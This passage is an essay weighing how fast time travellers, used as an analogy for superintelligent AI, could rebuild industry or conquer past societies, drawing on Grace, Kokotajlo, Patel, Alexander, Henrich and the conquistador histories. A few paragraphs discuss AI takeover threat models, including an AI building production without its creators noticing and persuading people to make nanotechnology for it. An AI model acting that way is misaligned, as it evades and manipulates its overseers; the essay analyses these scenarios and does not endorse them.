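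The results from the group with a real bicycle in view fit Grace's account well. These non-experts did about as well as the cycling experts because they could check the design when they needed it. Most of us never have to memorise how a bicycle is built, since there is usually one nearby. The travellers would lose that advantage with almost every object they knew.

Even so, the test took only five to ten minutes, and participants had no chance to build anything. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar objection under Grace's post. He was very confident that he could work out how a bicycle looks if he had a day or two to experiment and combine what he knew. A sceptical commenter offered to bet against him at even odds, and they settled on $500. Habryka was not an expert, though he had changed a few chains and adjusted some brakes. He agreed not to look anything up, and the commenter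 let him work with a friend who wasn't an expert either.

They had trouble deciding how to judge the result. The sceptic suggested that a bicycle expert could list the important features beforehand, and that the drawing should include about 90% of them. Habryka wanted lenient judging on anything a builder would obviously discover during assembly, and strict judging on anything that would be hard to discover that way. He and his friend filmed themselves and produced several drawings that he felt confident about. They wanted to run experiments, but he did not want to go outside because there were bicycles there. He asked to use 3D modelling software instead, and the sceptic agreed but still gave him less than an even chance. They could not tell from the videos whether he had understood enough, so they annulled the bet.

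The bet therefore supports neither side, but their discussion produced an idea for a better test. The sceptic said the most surprising result would be for Habryka to build a reasonable bicycle within a month from hardware store materials. Even this would probably be easier than building one in 1200. Habryka agreed that it was the more interesting question but didn't want to spend a month on it.

Such a test would quickly correct the mistakes that Lawson found, because a bicycle with its chain around both wheels fails the first time its rider tries to turn. The missing ball bearings would be harder to notice, because a bicycle without them still works and the builder might blame its stiffness on the wheels, the chain or the road. Trial and error readily exposes designs that fail outright, but it is less helpful for improving a poor design.

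### Know-how that no one person holds

Perfect memory would solve only part of the problem, because a society can do many things that no one person knows how to do. *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) defines the term as the gradual improvement of cultural traits as innovations build up across individuals and generations. This process can produce results far beyond what one person could invent.

This applies to hunting tools as well as microchips. *The cultural evolution of technology* argues that even foragers whose technology looks simple rely on equipment that none of them could have invented alone. Its example is the Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic, who needed fitted fur clothing, snow houses, lamps that burned animal fat, and harpoons and boats for hunting to live there. European explorers with far more scientific knowledge sometimes died in places where Inuit families raised children.

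The people who improve a tool may not understand why it works, either. Arizona State University's *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes research by a team that included Maxime Derex and the anthropologist Rob Boyd. Volunteers in chains of five moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each passed their last few attempts on to the next person. The wheels got faster along each chain, but the volunteers' understanding of the physics did not improve. If factories work similarly, an engineer may know that a process succeeds at one setting without knowing what else it depends on. That knowledge is enough while the materials stay the same, but a traveller would have to start with different ones.

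César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies, has suggested a unit called the personbyte, the most knowledge and know-how that one human nervous system can hold. A product that requires more than one personbyte needs a team, and one that requires more than a single company can hold needs a network of companies. Hidalgo argues that know-how spreads slowly because people learn it mainly by working with others who already have it, so a country cannot import an industry by buying the textbooks. Nobody can measure a personbyte precisely, but the idea helps explain why Kruel's hundred experts might do little better than Grace's lone chip engineer. They bring at most a hundred personbytes to Rome, and if making a chip takes many thousands, choosing cleverer experts will not make up the difference.

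In 2008 the designer Thomas Thwaites, then a student in London, tried something close to the traveller's task when he set out to build an electric toaster from raw materials. He bought a toaster for just under £4, took it apart and found about 400 parts. He limited himself to five materials: steel, copper, nickel, mica and plastic. He collected iron ore from an old mine and tried to smelt it in a homemade furnace, guided by a sixteenth-century book because modern methods required industrial equipment. The metal was too brittle to use, so he smelted a small amount in a microwave oven. He couldn't get crude oil to make plastic, so he melted down scrap, and he got his nickel from commemorative coins. After nine months he had spent about £1,190, roughly 300 times the price of the toaster he was copying. When he plugged his toaster into the mains, it worked for about five seconds before the heating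 element melted.

Thwaites had trains, scrap plastic and a microwave oven, which a traveller to Rome would not have. But he was an amateur working largely alone, and he was copying a toaster designed for mass production. A Roman smith could have supplied him with usable iron, and he could have toasted bread on a fork over a fire. His project is good evidence that one person cannot replace a production chain, but weaker evidence about what travellers could achieve if they hired skilled craftsmen and accepted any device that did the job.

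The research on groups also suggests when a single traveller might achieve a lot. *What makes us smart* (2023) argues that inventions usually recombine ideas and technologies already circulating in a community. This would explain why several people have so often invented the same thing independently, as with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. If a society has all the elements of an invention except one, a traveller who supplies the last one could get quick results. A traveller to 1700 could do this with the hollow-based rifle bullet, but not with a computer chip, because nearly all of the chip's elements would be missing.

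### A century of other people's work

Kruel's critics and defenders argued about this problem years before Grace's post. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel used antimatter to show that people can know how to make something without being able to make enough of it. Physicists can produce antimatter, and half a gram would be as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but he cited an estimate that making that much would take 2 billion years.

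One commenter replied that the conquistadors had improvised, even climbing a volcano to collect sulphur for gunpowder, and that modern soldiers in Rome would do the same. A sceptic answered that there is a limit to what someone can improvise with only a pocket knife and a volcano. Even if a modern engineer in Rome knew how to forge steel, refine oil, design circuits and write software, the sceptic argued, most of this knowledge would be useless there. The engineer could enslave everyone on the continent and still be unable to make a single processor. With patience, a long life and a lot of luck, the engineer might get something working within a century or so, but that would give the Romans a hundred years to stop the project if they disliked it.

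The first commenter thought the comparison failed here, because an AI system might have those centuries to itself. The commenter's example was an upload, a human mind copied onto a computer, which might run so fast that it experienced thousands of years before the people outside had even discussed the threat. The commenter cited *That Alien Message*, a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the charity that Kruel was criticising. In the story, people on Earth notice the stars flickering in what looks like a binary message. The senders live far more slowly than humans, so humanity has a very long time to study each part of the message and plan a response.

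Another participant said that this missed the point, because the century consists of other people's work, which extra thinking time does not get done. Even if the engineer's industry grew exponentially, it would grow slowly at first, and events outside anyone's control might upset the plan in the meantime. The sceptic confirmed that this was the argument.

Suppose a processor takes 100 years to make in Rome, with 30 years spent deciding what to do and 70 spent doing it. A mind that thinks infinitely fast would still need the 70 years. But the first commenter also said that a good idea can save a lot of work. If 40 of the 70 years go on furnaces that crack and alloys that fail, a planner who got everything right the first time would need only 30 years to do the work. The dispute depends on how many of these failures a better thinker could foresee, which neither side estimated.

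Kruel himself doubted that thinking could replace much trial and error. He argued that nobody can tell in advance where undiscovered ideas lie, so finding them takes many people trying many approaches, including some that look useless. This objection is stronger against the upload than against the engineer in Rome, who already knows that a processor is possible and that silicon is a good material for it. The engineer mainly lacks workers, materials and equipment.

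The claim that Rome would have a century to respond also depends on whether the Romans wanted to stop the engineer. They might not, if the early results were cheaper iron and better ploughs. Kruel similarly claimed that an AI system could not build a new Intel or Apple within a few years without its creators noticing. He accepted that a system that already had advanced nanotechnology (machines that assemble products from molecules) could take over the world. Such a system would bring much of its production chain with it, whereas his hundred experts would bring almost none. An AI without nanotechnology would first have to get it, and a commenter suggested that it might persuade people to make it.

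### What travellers could do with few tools

Grace's critics often argued that rediscovery is much easier than discovery. An inventor doesn't know whether a problem has a solution, and may give up just before finding it or spend years on something impossible. Travellers would avoid much of this waste. One reader thought a lack of ideas and customers had held back each generation of tools at least as much as the difficulty of making them, and suggested that with the right knowledge, a step that once took twenty years could easily take one. At that pace, the 41 steps from 1200 to 2020 would take 41 years. The reader who worried about steel allowed for the cost of building the machines in the earlier guess of three to ten generations, or roughly 75 to 250 years.

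The same optimistic reader thought that one person could introduce the bicycle about 600 years early if they knew in detail how it works and were willing to start with something like a blacksmith's apprenticeship. If this took a lifetime, the bicycle might be only 550 years early. This answers Grace's worry about the bicycle expert well, because the hosts already have much of the know-how that the expert lacks. But an apprenticeship takes years, and an expert who had to learn a new trade for every part would soon run out of time.

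Some knowledge needs hardly any equipment. Another reader thought that Grace's account was most true of technology, less true of science and least true of mathematics, which people can keep in their heads and in books. A clever traveller might make a good career in 1200 by reconstructing as much modern mathematics as possible, although the local mathematicians would probably be better at proofs in the style of Euclid. Scientific theories would be harder to establish, because few people will believe in cells before they can look through a microscope. The reader also hoped that the theory of computation might lead to an early mechanical computer. Someone else replied that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer he designed in the 1830s, had apparently never been built because clockwork of that quality is so hard to make.

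The medical examples that readers suggested are more practical: pasteurisation, preventing scurvy, and using cowpox, a mild disease, to protect people from smallpox. Edward Jenner tested the cowpox method in 1796 by putting material from a milkmaid's sores into small cuts in a boy's arm. A traveller to 1200 could do the same with a blade, if they could find and recognise cowpox and persuade someone to take part.

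Persuading people to use a remedy might take longer than treating them with it. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in 1747 that oranges and lemons cure scurvy, but the British navy did not issue lemon juice routinely until 1795, even though it was losing many sailors to the disease and lemons needed no new production chain. A traveller with an effective remedy might still need a ruler's support before many people used it.

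Grace's argument is a stronger objection to industrialising Rome than to conquering it, because Kokotajlo's travellers need only a slight lead over their neighbours to conquer. It still applies to conquest if rivals copy the first new weapon, because the next improvement may need a machine that nobody in the country can build.

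## The case that a fast learner could rebuild industry quickly

Grace's travellers know about many things they cannot make, but they could learn to make some of them on the job. Kokotajlo relied on this idea when he discussed Rome with Patel and Scott Alexander in April 2025.

### A plan without the know-how

During an argument about bottlenecks, Alexander asked Patel whether anything would still hold progress back if, a year after superintelligence arrived, factories were producing a million robots a month and perhaps 10,000 automated laboratories. Patel found this hard to reason about. He compared it to the emperor Constantine deciding to mechanise Rome and asking for the next step, which nobody in the discussion suggested.

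Kokotajlo could accept the comparison because AI 2027 already allows for the difficulty. He said other people had imagined a superintelligence that emails its designs to a laboratory and has nanotechnology almost at once. The superintelligences in his scenario start with an overall plan but have to acquire the know-how through learning by doing, which means improving by making or trying things repeatedly. Companies build and test the superintelligences' designs, then report back. He concluded that he and Patel agreed about the process but disagreed about its speed. Patel guessed that a self-sufficient robot economy would take ten years, and Kokotajlo guessed one.

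Kokotajlo did not choose between his figures of 200 years and 20 years for Rome. Neither would measure the effect of fast learning alone, because hardly anyone in the 2,000 years before the Industrial Revolution was trying to industrialise. Suppose Romans who tried steadily, without visitors, would have needed 400 years. Travellers who did it in 200 would then be ten times as fast as history but only twice as fast as those Romans. Researchers today are already trying to cure cancer and build better robots, so a superintelligence would gain much less from deciding to try than the travellers did.

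Kokotajlo expected superintelligences to be fast because there would be about a million of them, they would think 50 or 100 times as fast as people, and they would learn more from each experiment than the best human could. He thought the extra learning mattered most. A made-up example shows why it might. Suppose the travellers need 60 attempts to build a furnace that works for cast iron, which Roman smiths rarely if ever made on purpose. Each attempt takes six weeks to build, dry and fire the furnace, then two weeks to work out what went wrong.

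| Learner | Attempts | Weeks per attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary travellers | 60 | 8 | 9.2 years |
| Travellers who think instantly | 60 | 6 | 6.9 years |
| Travellers who learn three times as much per attempt | 20 | 8 | 3.1 years |
| Travellers who do both | 20 | 6 | 2.3 years |

Thinking instantly saves a little over two years, while learning more from each attempt saves six. More copies would help if there were enough workers to build several furnaces at once, but the builders couldn't apply lessons from one furnace to another lit the same week.

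Kokotajlo argued that some people are better at learning by doing than others, so a superintelligence would be better than the best of them. That makes it likely that a superintelligence would learn more from each attempt, but he did not say how much more, and any figure would be a guess.

The experiment in which volunteers adjusted weights on a wheel is slight evidence against a fast learner having a large advantage. Physics and engineering students did no better than other students, according to a reader's comment in *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* (2019), a post on Alexander's former blog, Slate Star Codex. Letting volunteers pass on their theories did not help either, and sometimes hurt because their successors then tried a narrower range of settings. But all the volunteers were human and had only a few tries each. Someone who fully understood the physics could have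 calculated a good arrangement before touching the wheel.

### Hindsight against intelligence

Patel preferred to send people with hindsight rather than a superintelligence that knew nothing of the next 2,000 years, because the people would know the outline of later technology, starting with the steam engine and eventually reaching the railway. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could deduce that outline, including steam power and even the economic importance of automobiles.

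Patel is probably right about steam, because the Romans already had a demonstration. In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun as steam escaped through bent pipes. As far as anyone knows, nobody used it to do any work. The Romans knew that steam could move things but lacked almost everything else a useful engine requires, so Patel's outline is less valuable than it sounds. For the same reason, a superintelligence would gain little by deducing the outline and would have to do better at building the engine.

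Some useful knowledge can't be deduced. Malaria was common in ancient Rome, and quinine, which treats it, is found in the bark of the cinchona tree, which grows in the Andes. A superintelligence in Italy could not work out that a tree on an unknown continent had this property, but a traveller might remember it from school. The traveller would still need a ship that could cross the Atlantic. Hindsight is most valuable for accidental facts like this one. Intelligence should be more useful than hindsight where a few general principles determine the result, as with the force of steam on a piston. Patel and Kokotajlo both relied on intuition and offered no evidence about which advantage would be more useful in Rome.

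Alexander added what AI researchers call research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running. Someone trying to invent the next steam engine could try a thousand things. Alexander accepted that inventors make some discoveries by accident, but said they choose where to work, which accidents to leave themselves open to and which experiments to run deliberately. In the furnace example, travellers with good taste would skip many of the 60 attempts because they could see those had no chance of working.

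He also thought that good simulations would make real-world bottlenecks matter less. If engineers now do half their work by simulation and half by testing, he suggested, AI systems might change the split to 90% and 10%. For the same total amount of work, they would need only a fifth as much testing. The percentages were illustrative, but better simulation does reduce physical testing. Boeing reportedly tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner, which entered service in 1982, and only 11 for the 787, which it designed a generation later with much better computers.

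Boeing still took more than seven years to get the 787 from programme launch to the first airline flights, compared with about four for the 767, partly because suppliers delivered incomplete sections and the company ran short of fasteners. Simulation had reduced wing testing but had not removed the problems in the production chain. In Rome, simulating a furnace accurately would also require data on how the local clay behaves when hot, and somebody would have to heat the clay to get them.

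### Whether invention can follow a plan

Patel doubted that a plan would help much, however clever the planner. He thought Thomas Newcomen and James Watt were just tinkering when they developed the steam engine, and that nobody worked backwards from an Industrial Revolution to the machine that would start it. He pointed out that the engine came before thermodynamics, the theory that explains it. He also thought many improvements come from people nobody counts as researchers, such as a worker in a chip factory who finds a better way to run one step. An invention may also depend on advances in an unrelated industry. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, needed powerful chips that companies had developed for video games.

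Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, later told Patel that "intelligence explosion" was about as useful a name as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution. Physical power grew dramatically then, but he thought the name was misleading.

The history supports part of Patel's view. Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, more than a century before anyone had a theory of heat engines. But Newcomen knew what he wanted the engine to do. Patel also cited the Wright brothers as people who were just experimenting, but they were more systematic than that suggests. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables, they built a wind tunnel and tested as many as 200 model wings. They had a definite goal and a method for ruling out designs, even without a complete theory of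 flight.

The fact that nobody planned the Industrial Revolution also doesn't show that a plan would have failed. Nobody in 1700 could have had one, but the travellers would. People have sometimes moved quickly when they could plan backwards from a goal. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists soon saw that a bomb might be possible, and the United States tested one in July 1945. The planners did not know the best way to make the explosive material, so they paid for several methods at once. They could afford to because the United States had the world's largest industrial economy, which is what the travellers would be trying to create.

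Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, used the AI industry as his own example. He argued that if progress depended mostly on luck, huge companies that ran huge numbers of experiments should have been proportionally faster than small ones. Instead, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic had beaten larger companies despite having fewer researchers and less computing power, because they had a clear vision and pursued it more coherently. This is some evidence, but he chose companies that succeeded, and many small companies with a clear vision have failed and are mostly forgotten. OpenAI and Anthropic also benefited from a large company's exploration, since they relied on the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017.

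That is fairly good news for the travellers, since they already know the results of everybody else's exploration. But an AI company can run experiments without first making its own materials, whereas the travellers would have to make bricks before they could build a furnace. The company's speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast they could build one.

Alexander argued that even lucky discoveries are usually made by very clever people who have spent years on related work in a rich country. He gave the example of the diabetes drug Ozempic, which he said came from the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. The venom actually led to an earlier drug, exenatide, while Ozempic's active ingredient is a modified human hormone that works similarly. The real history still supports his point, because John Eng, who found the useful substance in the venom around 1990, was a specialist looking for unknown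 hormones. Alexander thought a superintelligence could go further and examine every biological molecule in the world.

Patel drew much of his scepticism from Henrich's work on culture. In March 2025, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, he asked Henrich what AI systems might achieve if they could share everything they knew. Henrich thought they had great potential, but he said that a huge number of innovations began when somebody copied something incorrectly and got a better result, and that chance meetings mattered too. He feared that a population of very similar AI systems would have too few of these accidents, though he agreed that people might find ways to put them back. He said he had no strong opinions on the subject.

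Alexander also gave examples of people who built things much faster than expected. He said SpaceX moved two to five times as fast as NASA, largely because Elon Musk pestered his engineers about every part. Musk's time is limited, but a superintelligence could assign a copy of itself to each of the 10,000 parts in a rocket's supply chain. Patel joked that such a system need not even be smart, since it only had to yell at every worker. He then replied that SpaceX had needed two decades of experiments that failed in unexpected ways. Its first three rockets failed to reach orbit, and the fourth succeeded in 2008, six years after Musk founded the company. Close supervision may have shortened the gaps between launches, but the engineers still learned from the failures.

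Alexander's other example was China, which went from poverty to advanced biological research within a few decades of Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Patel answered that China could copy Western technology, while a superintelligence would have no aliens to copy nanobots from. The travellers would be somewhere in between, because they know that aeroplanes exist and what they look like but have none to take apart.

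### Other routes to a cure

In his example of a million superintelligences in the 1960s, Patel assumes that curing cancer requires simulating a cell, and therefore modern chips. Alexander agreed that the task would be much harder if there were only one route, but thought there might be several, and that the superintelligences would look for the one with the fewest obstacles.

Medicine in the 1960s provides some evidence for his view. At the start of the decade, acute lymphoblastic leukaemia killed almost every child who had it. Doctors at St Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis then combined radiation with several existing drugs, and cured about half of the children in a trial that began in 1967, without needing to simulate a cell. A superintelligence in 1960 might have found the combination sooner, although it would still have had to wait years to learn whether the disease came back.

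Another cancer drug fits Patel's account better. In the 1960s the physicist Barnett Rosenberg passed electricity through a dish of bacteria to see how it affected their growth, and they stopped dividing. The cause turned out to be platinum from his electrodes. This discovery led to cisplatin, which now helps to cure most men with testicular cancer. A superintelligence that decided to test thousands of metal compounds on dividing cells might have found the drug without the accident, but it would have needed a reason to start with metals. Both cases suggest that 1960s industry could have produced cures for some cancers. For cancers that doctors still can't cure, nobody knows whether an easier route to a cure exists.

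### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich argues that humans owe their success more to cumulative culture than to individual intelligence. Some of his best-known evidence comes from European explorers who ran out of supplies and died in places where local people lived well, such as Inuit country. In his review of the book, *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Alexander stressed how many advantages the explorers had. They were often fit young men selected for education and intelligence, and they had no children or old people to feed.

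One case is the expedition of Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills, which left Melbourne on 20 August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. Four men made the final journey to the north coast, and one died on the way back. Burke, Wills and John King returned to their depot at Cooper's Creek on 21 April 1861, exhausted and starving. The men they had left there had departed that morning. According to The Dig Tree's *Surviving on Fish, Rats and Nardoo*, only a few basic rations remained. Mileposts in Australian History's *When Burke and Wills Ran Out of Food* (2021) explains that when their last camel died, they could no longer carry enough water to cross the Strzelecki Desert.

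The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave the explorers fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with edible spore cases. The men learned to gather nardoo themselves, but they grew weaker however much they ate. Wills wrote in his diary that he couldn't understand nardoo, which seemed to provide no nourishment. It contains an enzyme that destroys thiamine, or vitamin B1, and the National Museum of Australia attributes the men's illness to beriberi, which a lack of thiamine causes. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing the plant got rid of the enzyme. Accounts differ on what the explorers did wrong, and some put more weight on their failure to eat enough protein with the nardoo.

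Burke and Wills died around the end of June. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party found him on 15 September.

The explorers had about ten weeks to learn, and nardoo filled their stomachs, so each meal seemed to nourish them. A better learner might have suspected the preparation sooner, but would still have had little to guide them, since scientists did not discover vitamins until the twentieth century. King survived because he stayed with people who already had the know-how. Henrich told Patel that the camels on one such expedition escaped and did well, since they can smell water from far away and their bodies can detoxify plants.

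Patel said the interview had made him wonder whether superintelligence was "fake". Alexander thought the comparison with the explorers was unfair. Europeans had failed to feed themselves in the Australian desert, he said, but they had created an industrial civilisation. Aboriginal Australians had a head start of some 50,000 years in learning about the local plants. He argued that a team of ethnobotanists (scientists who study how people use plants) with the best modern technology would need far less time to find out which were safe to eat.

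Alexander cited no evidence for this, but it is hard to doubt. It is less helpful for measuring how much faster a clever learner would be. The first Australians needed to eat within days of arriving, so they must have identified many safe plants within a few generations, which is far less than 50,000 years. The ethnobotanists would also bring laboratories, whereas Kokotajlo's travellers would have to make their own equipment.

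Readers of Alexander's blog raised other doubts about Henrich's evidence. Henrich describes the Inuit hunting seals with a caribou antler probe and a harpoon with a polar bear bone spike, then cooking the meat over a soapstone lamp. One reader objected that stranded explorers only had to kill seals and eat them, and could have used metal from their ship. The same reader claimed that the Inuit ate seal raw, though another found that they cooked some of it. As in Alexander's reply about cancer treatments, an outsider may find a different route to the same result.

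Ellen Clarke and Cecilia Heyes made a more general criticism in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (2017). They found it reasonable to credit culture with human success, but said that Henrich never explains exactly what cultural learning is or how it works in the mind. Without that explanation, his cases can show that isolated people often fail in unfamiliar places, but we can't use them to estimate how much better a more capable learner would do.

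Henrich's examples from farming are more relevant to a fast learner, because the people in them had plenty of time. Bitter manioc, a root crop from South America, contains cyanide. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but people who eat it for years can still develop chronic poisoning. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon avoid this by scraping, grating and washing the roots, then leaving the pulp for two days before baking it. In Henrich's account, which Slate Star Codex quotes at length, the Portuguese took the crop to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the method, and cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa. (One of Alexander's readers guessed that a colleague from central east Africa would dispute this, and would probably say that people there know the dangers and mostly keep the crop for famines.)

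Farmers who judge by taste would take decades to notice the problem, and thinking faster would not make the symptoms appear sooner. A chemist could measure the cyanide in a root within a day. But that requires a chemical test, which a superintelligence in a society without chemistry would first have to develop.

The history of maize better shows what trained investigators can do. The ancient Mexicans soaked it in an alkaline solution, which releases the vitamin niacin. Europeans and Americans adopted the crop without the soaking, and those who ate little else developed pellagra, a disease that affected some three million Americans and killed up to 100,000. People had been eating unsoaked maize for about four centuries when Joseph Goldberger, a doctor in the US Public Health Service, began studying pellagra in 1914. Within two years he had strong evidence that poor diet caused it. In one experiment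 he fed eleven prisoners a diet based largely on maize, and six developed signs of the disease after about five months.

Goldberger could not have shortened those months by thinking harder. But he later helped show that dogs on a similar diet developed a comparable disease, black tongue, and recovered within days of getting the missing nutrient. Other researchers used sick dogs as a quick test, and by 1937 they had identified niacin as the cure.

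## What small invading groups did in history

A traveller who wants to conquer rather than industrialise might not need cast iron. As evidence, Kokotajlo cites three Iberian commanders who made huge conquests in the early sixteenth century with between 168 and about 1,500 men and, in his view, only a modest lead in technology. He wrote his first account of them after reading Wikipedia. Historians confirm most of his numbers but give a very different account of who did the fighting.

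### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés anchored near present-day Veracruz in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses. The University of Idaho's *Aztec Empire in 1519* also lists ten cannon, some lighter guns, war dogs, and 200 to 300 enslaved Cubans and Africans who carried loads and cooked. The familiar figure of 500 men leaves out more than a third of the party.

In September he fought Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded but not conquered. The Tlaxcalans had weapons of wood and stone, and Spanish arms were better in almost every category. According to HistoryNet, they still repulsed his horsemen in the first clash, then lured his main force into a chase by pretending to retreat. Kokotajlo later read a long history of the campaign and noted that the Spaniards won seven battles against forces five to fifty times as large before they reached the Aztec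 capital. He still thought that a determined local state could have destroyed them by attacking for several days without a break. The Tlaxcalan leaders decided instead to use the Spaniards against the Aztecs.

In his original summary, Kokotajlo dates this alliance to the summer of 1520 and describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking about rebelling. But several thousand Tlaxcalans were already with Cortés when he entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, in November 1519. Kokotajlo does mention earlier allies, but the Tlaxcalans were the most important. Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to govern through him. The historian Matthew Restall has argued that Cortés controlled much less during these months than he later told his king.

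In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with roughly 900 men to arrest Cortés, who had sailed without permission. Cortés defeated Narváez in a surprise night attack, and most of Narváez's soldiers joined him. While Cortés was away, the men he had left in the Aztec capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards fought their way out on the night of 30 June. Estimates of their dead range from 150, Cortés's own figure, to more than 800.

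He came back in May 1521 for the final siege. Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers, according to *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). About a thousand Spaniards were there at the end, so they must have had at least 99,000 allies, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's range of 80,000 to 200,000. Luis's *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* gives a few thousand Spaniards and a siege of 75 days. That figure may include every Spaniard who took part in the war, many of whom had died before the end.

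Most of the attackers spoke the same language as the defenders, and many were subjects of the Aztec Empire who had changed sides. At the end of June the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 more, whom they executed on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the Spaniards' allies then went home. They returned in July, once the defenders had retreated to one district of the city and looked likely to lose.

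Historians now treat the older story largely as the conquerors' own publicity. An Oxford University Press (2021) article on Tlaxcala calls the claim that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire a "blatant falsehood". In Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the archaeologist David Carballo describes the main eyewitness accounts as "Spanish men aggrandizing their own story".

It is not very surprising that a hundred thousand people with local knowledge could take a starving city, but it is surprising that the Spaniards, and not Tlaxcala, eventually ruled Mexico. When the city surrendered, the thousand Spaniards were very far from controlling the country, and Tlaxcala and the city-state of Tetzcoco seemed better placed to dominate the region. Establishing Spanish rule took much longer. Oxford University Press dates the conquest from 1517 to 1547, which makes thirty years for one region,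 ten more than Kokotajlo allowed a traveller in 1700 for the whole world.

Kokotajlo answered a similar objection by saying that the hosts have lost once they have no realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the consequences take a century to arrive. That test is hard to apply to Mexico, because in August 1521 Tlaxcala could probably still have destroyed the Spaniards, and its leaders could not have known that later ships would bring thousands more.

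### Pizarro in Peru

Pizarro met the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in the highlands of Peru, in November 1532 with 168 men and about 60 horses. He had turned back from two earlier voyages. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother. With some 40,000 troops nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, he felt he had little to fear. He came to the meeting with several thousand attendants, few of them armed. The Spaniards charged out of the buildings around the square, seized him and killed perhaps 2,000 or more people without losing a man.

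Pizarro's horsemen and swordsmen did most of the killing. He had only about a dozen handguns and a few small cannon, although Kokotajlo credits a volley of gunfire in his summary.

Atahualpa spent eight months as a captive, still giving orders, while his subjects collected gold and silver for his ransom. The delay may have helped Pizarro more than the treasure did, because about 150 more Spaniards arrived in April 1533. The Spanish executed Atahualpa in July, then won over peoples who resented Inca rule or had supported his brother, and entered the Inca capital, Cuzco, in November.

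World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas* contrasts the speed of that first year with the 36 years of guerrilla war that followed. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and besieged them in Cuzco. His armies wiped out several relief columns by trapping the horsemen in narrow valleys and rolling rocks onto them. The Incas had learned to beat cavalry on steep ground, but by then the Spaniards had many Andean allies and other colonies were sending help. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

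Kokotajlo thought the Inca leaders had made three mistakes that they would have avoided had they known Cortés's methods. They let Pizarro through their mountain defences, walked unarmed into his ambush, and obeyed Atahualpa after his capture. The third mistake depended on how the Inca state worked, so time travellers to Rome could not rely on the Romans repeating it. When the Persians captured the emperor Valerian in AD 260, his son went on ruling without him. Roman generals could also make a new emperor within weeks, so a captured emperor was of little use as a hostage.

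### Horses, steel and guns

In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo recorded his predictions before reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of both conquests, then checked them against it. He had guessed that steel armour was the most important Spanish technology, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. Afterwards he ranked horses first, followed by steel armour, steel weapons, guns and a new entry, ships. He said ships arguably belonged higher, because the boats Cortés used on the lake around Tenochtitlan were so important to his victory. He also thought the Aztecs might have stopped the Spaniards if they had learned to use long pikes against cavalry.

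This ranking is discouraging for travellers to Rome or medieval Europe, where soldiers already had horses and metal armour and had trained with both since boyhood. The travellers would have to rely on guns, which were less useful to Cortés than his horses. A modern rifle is far better than a matchlock, but the travellers would have to bring rifles or find a way to make them.

It is also debatable whether the Spanish lead was small. The Aztecs and Incas had no iron or horses and had never encountered either. One of Kokotajlo's readers cited a military historian who put military technology in the Americas thousands of years behind that of farming societies in Europe and Asia. Kokotajlo told another reader that he had meant the lead looked small on paper, because both armies were mainly men on foot with shields, bows and hand weapons. He agreed that it was very large if judged by results. That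 weakens the comparison with travellers who bring one better type of bullet to 1700, but it still supports his more cautious point that people are bad at using a list of equipment to guess who will win.

Travellers also shouldn't expect anyone to worship them. *Burying the White Gods* (2003), by the historian Camilla Townsend, traces the story that the Mexicans took the Spaniards for gods to writers such as Cortés's chaplain, who published his account in 1552 without ever having been to the Americas. Kokotajlo rejected the story too.

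### How much disease explains

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, argued that Kokotajlo had missed the main cause. He read the historians as saying that the American empires fell because Europeans brought diseases to which they had some immunity and their opponents had none, and that weapons and strategy mattered relatively little. He pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people shared their immunity, until late in the nineteenth century.

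Medical writers often take the same view. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls smallpox "the pivotal factor" in Cortés's victory, and *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* attributes the fall of Tenochtitlan more to smallpox than to Spanish strategy. Neither compares the effect of disease with that of the Spaniards' hundred thousand allies.

The dates fit this explanation better in Peru than in Mexico. Smallpox arrived in Mexico with Narváez's force in 1520 and took five months to reach the capital, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. By then Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, entered the capital, seized Moctezuma and fled the city. In Peru, an epidemic that most historians think was smallpox came several years before Pizarro. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two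 of his other sons then fought a civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro arrived.

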